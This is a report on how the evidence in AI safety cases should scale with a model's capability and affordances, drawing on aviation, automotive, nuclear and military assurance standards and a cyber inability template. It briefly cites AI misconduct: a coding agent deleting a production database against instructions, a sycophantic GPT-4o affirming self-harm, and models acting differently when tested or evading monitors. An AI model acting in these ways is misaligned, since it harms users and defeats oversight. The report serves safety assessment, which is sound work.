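# Matching the Evidence in an AI Safety Case to What the System Can Do

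## Safety cases, capabilities and the strength of evidence

A safety case is an organised set of reasons, backed by evidence, for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The developer normally writes it before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. A reviewer then examines it, and a regulator or company board uses it to decide. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and fields including aerospace, carmaking and health care now use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the rise of safety cases to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had mostly required companies to follow set design rules, and critics objected that such rules gave a company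 little reason to work out how its own plant might fail.

Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, dates mostly from 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies. Unlike a file of test results, a safety case has to explain why the results are enough, and its reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe. Buhl and colleagues divide a case into an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. In their sketch for an imaginary chatbot, the scope covers anyone with a free online account and allows for one year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people build around the model. Once the tools and prompts have improved by that much, the developer has to write a new case.

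### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety cases commonly separate claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that connects the two. Suppose a law firm uses a language model to summarise contracts on a computer with no network connection. The firm wants to know that the model will not leak the contracts.

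- Claim: the summariser cannot send client documents outside the firm.
- Argument: text can leave this computer only through a network link, a removable drive or a person who carries it out. The computer has no network hardware and no open ports, and everyone with a key to the room already has permission to read the contracts. The model therefore opens no new way out.
- Evidence: an engineer's inspection record for the hardware, the log of a test in which a technician tried and failed to send a file out, and the list of keyholders.

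Without an argument linking it to the claim, the inspection record would be weak evidence about leaks, because a reader could not tell whether the engineer had thought of every exit, including the printer. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, found this fault in a published template for AI safety cases, where the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack rested on evidence with no argument connecting the two. Engineers often chart these links in goal structuring notation, from a top-level goal down to the individual pieces of evidence.

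Safety cases are harder to make for AI. Engineers build an aircraft to a specification, whereas developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it. As Lee and colleagues point out, a supplier may also update a model without telling the businesses that depend on it, so a safety case may describe a system that is no longer in use. In the law firm's example, the claim about leaks would still hold if the model changed, because it rests on the hardware, but a claim that the summaries are accurate would need new evidence.

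Even in the industries where the method originated, critics say that safety cases can give false assurance because a good case is hard to write and review. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

### Danger, safety and assurance

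How dangerous a system is, how safe its developer has made it and how sure anyone can be of either are separate matters. Danger concerns the harm that the system could do without protection. Engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard, and they define risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe. Safety concerns the risk that remains after the developer has removed some hazards and reduced others. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about safety is true. (The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities by an international group of scientists, gives the word to the whole process of finding out whether a system performs as intended.)

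A nuclear power station is dangerous, but decades of records support the judgement that its operators have made it fairly safe. There is no such evidence for an untested AI model, although it may be harmless.

Several recent announcements by AI companies are easy to misread without this distinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how, in 2025, some developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed a dangerous capability threshold, and applied stronger protections as a precaution. By July 2026, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, multiple developers' evaluations no longer ruled out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and some developers reported the same for cyberattacks. These statements are about assurance, and are compatible with a model that would help an attacker a great deal or only a little.

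The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failing to find risks does not show that they are low, especially when testers have had limited access or resources. The worst behaviour a test uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations missed how strongly a version of GPT-4o flattered its users, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute concludes that current tests cannot, in general, rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

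Assurance is the subject here. Danger and safety come into it because they determine how much assurance a decision needs.

### The same model in two jobs

Four more terms describe factors that affect whether a model causes harm. The first is capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". The condition matters because a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still know how. A model's propensity is what it tends to do. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which usually refused to write harmful content but would produce it for users who had found a way round its training.

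Affordances are the tools, access, permissions, time and users that a model has, and they determine what its capabilities can affect. A model in cold storage can do nothing. Affordances can also extend what a system can achieve. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers unaided but can browse the web to find a calculator. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm. Some remove affordances, as when the law firm leaves out the network card. Others change the model's propensities, such as training it to refuse, and others monitor the model's actions and intervene.

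Suppose the law firm now sets up the same model, unchanged, as an agent, which is a system that carries out tasks by itself over many steps. The agent has an employee's login and can read and send email, edit the document store, run code and pay invoices.

| | Offline summariser | Agent with company credentials |
|---|---|---|
| What a failure can do | Mislead a lawyer who relies on the summary | Delete files, leak contracts, pay the wrong people |
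| Evidence about capability | Accuracy on a sample of contracts | Skill with code, email and payment systems, including skill at breaking into others |
| Evidence about propensity | How often it invents or slants a clause | Whether it exceeds its instructions, or obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email |
| Evidence about safeguards | Inspection of the computer, spot checks against the contracts | Tests of permission limits and monitoring, and of whether staff can stop the agent and undo its work |

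The right-hand column requires far more evidence, even though the model is the same. Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, mentions a real case in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) in which a coding system wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. If the offline summariser had ignored its instructions in the same way, it would have produced a bad page of text.

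Capability matters just as much as affordances. A much weaker model with the same login might delete a folder by mistake, but it could not plan an intrusion into a client's network, so the firm would need no evidence about whether it was inclined to try. Sharkey and colleagues treat capabilities and affordances as independent quantities and argue that a system should get more scrutiny as either increases. They also recommend an audit before any decision to give a system more affordances.

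### Four families of argument

Different arguments need different kinds of evidence, so the amount is not all that matters. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make about catastrophic harm into four families, and explains them through the example of why a robber will not steal a diamond.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. In a control argument, the developer claims that restrictions and monitoring prevent a catastrophe that the system might otherwise cause. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the system could cause a catastrophe but would not. In a deference argument, people rely on a credible AI adviser's judgement that the system is safe.

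Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the families in that order as AI grows more powerful. Inability arguments fail first, because a system that could do half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to keep copies of itself running. Control arguments work for longer, but they depend on a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses. The team must be about as good as the system and its users at finding ways round the restrictions, which becomes doubtful once a system can devise plans that no human on the team would think of. Developers then have to rely on trustworthiness arguments, which rest on the prediction that good behaviour in tests will continue in use. When systems produce more work than people can check, other AI systems may be the only reviewers that can keep up.

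The paper also rates individual arguments on three scales. Practicality measures how soon a developer could make the argument. "Strong" means a leading company could do the work within a year, and "weak" means it would take an unprecedented research breakthrough. Maximum strength measures how much confidence the argument could give at best. A "strong" argument could reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level by itself, a "moderate" one could do so together with others, and a "weak" one only adds support. Scalability measures how capable a system can become before the argument fails. "Moderate" means the argument still works for systems able to automate at least half of cognitive tasks, by economic value, in a large economy. "Strong" means the argument still works when people can no longer reliably evaluate what the systems produce.

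| Argument | Family | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Inability | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak |
| Monitoring by other models | Control | Strong | Strong | Weak to moderate |
| Making the system write out its reasoning | Control | Strong | Strong | Moderate |
| Testbeds, where developers must predict the behaviour of specially trained models | Trustworthiness | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
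| Formal proof of a safety property | Trustworthiness | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Reliance on truthful AI advisers | Deference | Moderate | Varies | Strong |

None of the sixteen arguments in the paper gets full marks on all three scales. Those that a developer could use soon and that could support a safety case on their own tend to fail as systems improve. The ratings are the judgements of four people in March 2024, and the overall pattern is more useful than any single rating.

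The first step of the predicted progression has occurred. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues wrote that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes anywhere they might plausibly end up. Two years later, developers who cannot rule out high biological or cyber risk can no longer use a simple inability argument in those fields and must show that their safeguards work.

But the ordering by power leaves out affordances, which can move a system from one kind of argument to another just as a gain in capability can. An inability argument deliberately ignores affordances, since it has to hold even if the developer gave the model away. The case for the law firm's offline summariser is the simplest sort of control argument, which Clymer and colleagues call isolation. Once the firm gives the model a login, it is no longer isolated, and the case needs monitoring, evidence of trustworthiness,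 or both, even though the model's power has not changed.

Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that this line of work concentrates on testing a finished model. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, rather than because they don't crash in tests. A safety case, they say, should also cover the choice of training data, the training methods and the organisation that builds the model, and evidence about the organisation may matter more as capability rises. If they are right, a more capable system needs evidence from earlier in its development as well as harder tests at the end.

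Sharkey and colleagues say which direction scrutiny should move, and Clymer and colleagues roughly order the kinds of argument. Neither group says how much evidence is enough, and even the illustrative targets in the founding papers differ. Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an example, a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over the period of deployment, where a catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. For a one-year deployment, the two figures differ by a factor of ten thousand, so evidence that easily supports the looser target might be worthless for the stricter one. The central question is therefore what rule should link a system's capability and affordances to the evidence its developer must produce.

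## How other engineering fields tie evidence to hazard

Several older branches of engineering already have a rule that ties evidence to hazard. Their standards use different words, but most follow the same steps. An engineer takes one function of a system, such as braking, works out what would happen if it failed, and assigns the result to one of a few hazard classes. The class, often combined with a second factor, determines the function's assurance level, which sets how much evidence, rigour and independent checking the function needs. For each level, the standard lists what the project has to produce.

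Because the hazard classification comes first, nobody can see the test results and then decide how much testing was enough. The required evidence can also differ within one product. An aircraft maker needs far more evidence for the software that moves the rudder than for the software that dims the reading lights.

### Factories, cars and aircraft

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, covers functions that protect people from a hazard, such as a circuit that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank climbs too high. Suppose the pressure climbs too high once in ten years, and the plant's owner will tolerate a burst no more than once in 5,000 years. The circuit may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, and this circuit needs SIL 2.

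| Level | Functions needed once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Functions needed more often or all the time: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

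The level also determines which development techniques the standard recommends and who may assess the result. At SIL 1 the assessor can be a colleague who is independent of the project, but at SIL 4 it has to be a separate organisation.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which combines three scores into a safety level. Severity runs from 1 to 3, where 3 means life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure, from 1 to 4, measures how often a car is in a situation where the failure could cause harm. Controllability, from 1 to 3, measures how hard it is for the driver or others nearby to avoid that harm. The standard gives the levels in a table, but adding the scores produces the same result. A total of 10 means level D, the most demanding, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed scores 3, 4 and 3, which means level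 D. If the steering could lock only in a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, exposure would drop to 1 and the function would need only level A, even though the crash would be just as deadly.

Aviation regulators approve most software under DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. It sorts software into levels by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it, and each level has a set of objectives. The developer has to meet some of these "with independence", which means that whoever checks a piece of work cannot be the person who produced it.

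| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to some on board | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much less safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

(Counts for level C vary slightly. *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway's NASA study of the standard, gives 63.) The main change from level B to level A is in who does the checking. Level A adds only two objectives, but the number that need an independent check rises from 18 to 30.

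DO-178C gives little justification for its individual objectives, so Holloway set out to reconstruct the argument behind them. Of the 71 objectives at level A, the highest level, 21 seemed to bear directly on whether the software is correct and 36 on how confident anyone can be in its correctness. The remaining 14 only set the context. The requirement to test every statement in the code is one of the 36. A program can be correct even if the tests skipped some of its statements, but there is then less reason to believe that it is. By this count, about half of the level A objectives concern assurance in the strict sense.

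### Severity and control in the military standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the standard that comes closest to the problem of AI affordances. It rates most hazards by severity and probability. For software, it replaces probability with the software's degree of control, on the grounds that the probability of a single software function failing is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be estimated from historical data. Engineers assess how directly the software could cause the harm and whether anything could intervene in time.

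Failures fall into four classes of severity. A catastrophic failure could kill or permanently disable someone, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss at least a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and a negligible one would do less than that. Combining severity with control gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most demanding.

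| How much control the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: it acts, and nothing can reliably step in before the harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: it acts but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism, or it shows a warning that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant: someone or something else must complete its commands, and there are several independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
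| 4. Influential: it informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid harm | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 5 requires nothing. Index 4 requires tests aimed specifically at safety. Index 3 requires more thorough safety tests and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

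Suppose a program monitors the pressure in a rocket's fuel tank while a crew fills it. A burst tank could kill the crew, so the severity is catastrophic whatever the program's role. In the first version, the program draws a graph and suggests when to slow the pump. The tank has a mechanical relief valve that opens by itself, so the crew will be safe even if the suggestion is wrong or they ignore it. This puts the program in category 4, with an index of 3. The project must analyse the requirements and architecture and test thoroughly, but it doesn't have to review the code.

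Now the engineers remove the relief valve and let the program run the pump. If the program misjudges the pressure, the tank may burst before anyone can react. The program is now in category 1 with an index of 1, so the project must also analyse the detailed design and the code, even if the pressure calculation has not changed.

In a version between these two, the program still only gives advice, but the tank has no relief valve. When the pressure climbs, an alarm appears and a crew member must hit the stop button at once. A person still decides, as in the first version, but the standard puts this program in category 2 because the tank will burst if the alarm fails to appear. For a catastrophic hazard, that means index 1, the same as for full autonomy. Keeping a person in the loop therefore reduces the evidence required only when the person, or some other protection, would prevent the harm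 without the software's help.

Under the standard, a gap in the evidence also counts as risk, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the software. If a project skips or doesn't finish any task required for index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The entry is serious for index 2, medium for 3 and low for 4. The programme manager then chooses between paying for the missing work and preparing a formal case for accepting the risk. A representative of the people who will use the system must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

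These rules are due for revision. In their presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, Defense Department officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) report that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, a 2025 paper, criticizes the standard for giving little detail on which measures suit each level of risk, and recommends that military projects borrow from the car industry's standard.

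### Laboratories and simulations

Unlike the engineering levels, which tie evidence to hazard, biosafety levels mainly determine containment, such as air filters, sealed cabinets and full-body suits. They run from 1, for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to 4, for agents such as the Marburg virus, which is often fatal and has no approved treatment. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on them.

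ASME V&V 40, a standard for computer simulations of medical devices, is closer to the military scheme. It bases the evidence a simulation needs on how much the simulation influences a decision and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. If the maker of a heart valve uses a simulation only to choose which designs to test on the bench, bench testing will probably reveal any error. If the simulation replaces the bench test, it has much more influence, so the maker needs much better evidence that it matches reality. As with the fuel tank, the evidence needed depends on what other safeguards could stop an error from harming a patient.

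Across these schemes, a higher level can bring a stricter numerical target, a more rigorous process or a more independent checker. IEC 61508 raises all three. DO-178C raises rigour and independence but sets no failure rate for software, and MIL-STD-882E mostly raises rigour. The standards rely heavily on process for a simple arithmetical reason, even though numerical targets seem the most informative because they state the acceptable failure rate directly.

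### How much testing a failure rate needs

Suppose a function fails with probability p each time it runs, independently of other runs. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To set an upper limit on p with 95 per cent confidence after n clean runs, a tester finds the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent, because a function with a higher failure rate would probably have failed by then. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After a thousand clean runs, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the function fails no more than about three times in a thousand runs.

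Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this as a reasonable requirement for a critical system. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But demonstrating by testing that a system meets the requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

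Testing many copies at once does not shorten testing enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years, and budgets for testing such systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

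Accepting less than 95 per cent confidence would still require a great deal of testing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a tester with no earlier knowledge of a program sees it run for some period without failing, the chance that it will run for the same period again is only one half. A billion hours without failure would therefore give even odds of another billion. A tester who has time for only a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that the program will probably last a million, must have more or less believed that before the test began.

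Both papers examine possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears, measure how quickly the program improves, and extrapolate. In data from one command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures rose three- to fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The frequent faults show up early and the very rare ones remain, so each further improvement takes more testing than the last. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to a program from an earlier experiment and calculated that it would reach the aviation target after 23 faults were removed, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find.

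The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in any hour is about one in a hundred million, which is too low to measure directly. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be as high as one in a hundred. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who gave a million inputs to 27 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the teams never speak to one another, because some inputs are hard for every team.

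### Process as a substitute

Butler and Finelli concluded that the industry would have to lower its reliability requirements or stop trying to confirm them by experiment, and that neither option was "very appealing". Aircraft software standards took the second course. Their drafters considered numerical requirements for software errors but rejected them because the available methods did not give trustworthy enough results. The aviation target of one in a billion formally excludes software faults. On a page he maintained at NASA, Butler concludes that, since nobody can measure such reliability, developers should use the most rigorous methods they have, which in his view means mathematical proof.

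The weakness in this reasoning is that if no test can confirm that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, no test can confirm that a rigorous process produces such programs either. Littlewood and Strigini describe the position behind the aviation standard as being that the required failure rate cannot be proven, so "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". They also estimated that if a company has used the same method on n projects and every one has met its target, the chance that the next will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming that the projects are similar and that nobody knew anything about the method beforehand. After ten successes, the next project would still have a one in twelve chance of missing its target. In most cases, nobody has even checked whether the earlier projects met theirs.

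Integrity levels make the difficulty worse by attaching a number to a process. IEC 61508 assigns a failure rate to each level and recommends techniques for reaching it. The standard "highly recommends" statistical testing at SIL 4, the highest level, although its own guidance says, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, that such testing can hardly demonstrate the highest reliabilities. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a twenty-year retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what a system's level implied about its actual dependability.

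They also noticed that careful reviews and proofs, which aim to remove every fault, support the claim that a program probably has no faults but offer no particular support for the claim that it fails once in 100 million hours. A reviewer might reasonably be 99 per cent sure that a small program has no faults and still have no idea how often it would fail if it had one.

The best defence of the standards is their record. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Holloway observed that no fatal accident on a commercial aircraft had been attributed to a software error, and that software had nearly eliminated one of the most common kinds of accident, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Even with those crashes, very few industries have a comparable record. But Holloway added that without knowing why the standard had worked, it was hard to predict whether it would keep working.

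Littlewood and Strigini prefer to require less reliability from the software. Under draft guidelines for British nuclear power in the early 1990s, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. This replaces an unprovable claim about one component with several modest claims that engineers can test, provided that the components do not fail together.

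### What carries over to AI

Feakins and colleagues see a "potential analogue" between integrity levels and the capability levels that AI companies have set for themselves. They point out that integrity levels usually rest on industry standards, while the companies' levels rest on voluntary commitments, and they would like common standards for each hazard the companies' levels cover. They acknowledge the long-standing doubts about integrity levels but think equivalents for AI could still clarify what developers have done and how they measured it.

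An integrity level specifies how reliable a protective function has to be, and the engineer derives it from the size of the hazard and the risk that people will tolerate. A capability level describes the hazard, so comparing it to an integrity level skips the step of deciding how reliable the safeguards must be. To supply that step, a developer would have to say something like "this model could help with a biological attack, so its misuse filter may miss at most one serious attempt in 1,000". Without such a figure, a capability level is closer to a biosafety level, because it requires the developer to put safeguards in place but doesn't specify how good the evidence for them must be.

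MIL-STD-882E may be a better guide, because its second axis is close to what this report calls affordances. When the law firm's model only summarises contracts offline, it informs lawyers who can read the contracts themselves, so it falls in category 4. When it pays invoices as an unsupervised agent, it falls in category 1, and its index is 1 if it could lose the firm $10 million. The index would fall to 2 if a partner had to approve each payment and the firm's bank ran several independent checks. These are sensible results for a technology the standard was not written for. Its treatment of missing evidence would also be easy to adopt. A developer that had not finished its tests would have to record a high risk and find someone willing to sign for it.

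The list of evidence is harder to transfer. Index 1 requires an analysis of the code, but a language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set in training, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a program. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal proof will work for systems this complex, since it is already difficult for ordinary software. A more basic problem is that DO-178C, as Holloway shows, relies on the assumption that software which correctly meets its requirements will also be safe, because other engineers have already worked out what the requirements should be. No one has written requirements for everything a general-purpose model might do, so there is no complete set to check it against.

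A developer can put a million prompts to a model in far less time than it takes to fly an aircraft for a million hours, so the 3/n rule can give useful bounds on common and visible failures. It can't do so for the targets in the founding papers on AI safety cases. The looser target is a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe over a deployment, and demonstrating it would take some 3,000 deployments without a catastrophe. The stricter target is a chance of one in ten million per year, which would take 30 million years without one.

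The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and that the main doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment was trustworthy. The doubt is greater with AI, because an attacker searches for a prompt that works rather than choosing prompts at random, and a model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Redundancy raises the same concern as it did for the 27 programs. If a developer uses one model to monitor another, and both learned from similar data, they may well have the same blind spots, so multiplying their failure rates is not justified.

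The severity scales also stop too soon. MIL-STD-882E puts a hazard that could cause a single death in its top class, along with anything worse. A faulty forklift and a model that could help start a pandemic would therefore require the same evidence if their software had the same degree of control. Extending the scale is not straightforward. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, its severity would seem to be infinite, and multiplying severity by probability would give the same answer for every such model.

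Perhaps the most important difference is in the first step, classification. An engineer knows what a fuel pump does, but an AI developer has to rely on imperfect tests to find out what a model can do. The classification therefore needs its own evidence. Mistakes in it are hard to catch, because a model classified too low will get only the lighter checks meant for a harmless one.

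## Inability arguments step by step

If a developer can show that a model is too weak to do serious harm, the safety case needs little else. Developers relied on this inability argument before anyone wrote it out. They tested for dangerous abilities, found none that worried them and released the model. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published the first detailed template for the argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. Clymer and colleagues had already described inability arguments in general. The template covers one danger, cyberattacks, in enough detail for a critic to challenge each step.

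It consists of a chain of claims, each of which should follow from the one below it. In simplified form, the main example runs as follows:

1. Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. Even without safeguards, the system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks, and it poses no risk of novel ones.
3. With the system's help, a person who has technical skills but no security training still could not find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as an apprentice security worker. (Similar claims cover other attackers and targets.)
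4. The system scores below apprentice level on two sets of hacking puzzles, one about finding weaknesses and one about exploiting them.
5. In a properly run test of a stated kind, these were its scores.

A tester can observe only the scores in line 5. The developer gets from those scores to line 1 by two kinds of inference. Decomposition breaks a broad claim into parts, and works only if the parts cover the whole claim. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, and works only if the two things are similar enough. Goemans and colleagues write these conditions into the case as claims that need their own support. They call a reason to doubt any part of the case a defeater.

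### Choosing which attacks to test

The first decomposition divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. Together these cover every attack by definition, but nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. For novel attacks, the developer instead promises to watch for them after release, to revise the safety case if any appear and to take the model offline quickly in an emergency. This is the claim for which Feakins and colleagues found evidence but no argument. It isn't an inability claim either, since the model might be able to invent a new attack, and safety would then depend on how fast the company reacted. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that the harm might come faster than the response, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

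For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each consisting of an actor, a route to harm and a target. Actors range from novices to well-funded states, and targets range from poorly defended systems to hardened infrastructure. Routes include writing malicious software and sending deceptive messages tailored to one victim. The developer then infers that a system harmless under every risk model on the list is harmless altogether. This inference fails if the list has a gap, and some gaps are hard to avoid because governments keep certain attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest working with national cybersecurity agencies.

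The template defines help as raising a person to a higher tier of skill, which leaves other gaps. This definition does not cover a system that lets experienced criminals attack ten times as often, because their tier stays the same, or one that carries out attacks by itself, because it is not helping a person. Goemans and colleagues list both as subjects for further research.

Testing every combination of actor, route and target would be expensive. The template therefore requires tests only for the "easiest" risk models, which need the least sophisticated abilities that could still do unacceptable harm, on the assumption that a system that can't manage those can't manage anything harder. This inference is less safe than it would be for lifting weights, where anyone who can't lift 20 kilograms can't lift 50 either, because the ranking of difficulty comes from people. AI Security Institute's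 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly, but easily completes others that humans find hard. A model might be poor at talking a beginner through an attack and very good at spotting a flaw in 100,000 lines of code, which people would rank as the expert's job.

A developer can check for this by testing some harder tasks as well. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70 of the institute's puzzles in four tiers: 18 for technical non-experts, 25 for apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 for practitioners with three to ten, and 8 for experts with more than ten. If a model's success rate falls steadily as the tiers get harder, the human ranking is a reasonable guide for that model. If the model fails apprentice tasks but solves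 expert ones, the developer can't infer from its failure on the easiest risk model that it would fail the harder ones, and has to test those directly.

### Turning an attack into a puzzle

Nobody can responsibly test a model by letting it attack a real power grid, so the developer substitutes proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a deliberately flawed system and find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to grade, since the solver either finds the string or doesn't. The developer then infers that a model that fails these challenges would also fail to help with the real attack.

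How a bad proxy misleads depends on who would do the parts of the attack it leaves out. If the puzzle omits the hardest part and the model would have to carry out the whole attack alone, the puzzle is easier than the attack. A model that fails the puzzle would then almost certainly fail at the attack, but a model that passes may still be harmless, which gives the developer a false alarm. The institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks, had this bias in mid-2026 because they had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

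But a low score is no reassurance if the model is helping a person who can already solve the puzzles and needs it only for the part that the test left out. For example, a criminal group might be good at exploiting known flaws but very bad at planning a month-long intrusion across a large network. Two sets of short puzzles would not reveal that a model was good at this planning. The developer therefore has to show that the proxies include the steps where the chosen actor would get stuck without the model.

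The pass mark also needs evidence, because calling a score "below apprentice level" requires knowing how apprentices score. Goemans and colleagues would ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt the puzzles with only internet search, though volunteers may lack a real attacker's motivation. The alternative is to ask experts for estimates. The AI Security Institute has timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Two further defeaters concern how tasks are chosen and scored. A company in a hurry to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly, and scoring tasks separately may miss what the model can do when it combines its skills.

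### What each kind of test can rule out

The developer also has to choose how to run the test. The template offers automated tests, automated tests with some human guidance, and experiments in which people use the model. Simple question sets are cheaper than any of these. Buhl and colleagues also list a report by external red-teamers as possible evidence. An inability argument depends on what the model's poor performance on the test would rule out.

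| Evidence | What a poor result helps to rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | The model knows, or can work out unaided, what an attacker would ask | Whether it could find the answer with tools |
| Automated agent tasks | The model can do such tasks alone, with the tools and budget provided | Whether it could help a person who does part of the work |
| Expert red-teaming | People with similar skill and time could easily get dangerous help | What more patient or inventive attackers would find |
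| Controlled trial of human uplift | The model improves similar people's results by more than the trial's upper limit | Smaller improvements, more skilled users and newer models |

Question sets are useful mainly for weak models. A model that gets elementary questions wrong is unlikely to be a good adviser, but one that gets expert questions right may or may not be dangerous, so a high score ends the inability argument without establishing much else. Unlike the other methods, red-teaming can find a route to harm that the developer didn't list, though failing to find one is weaker evidence than finding one.

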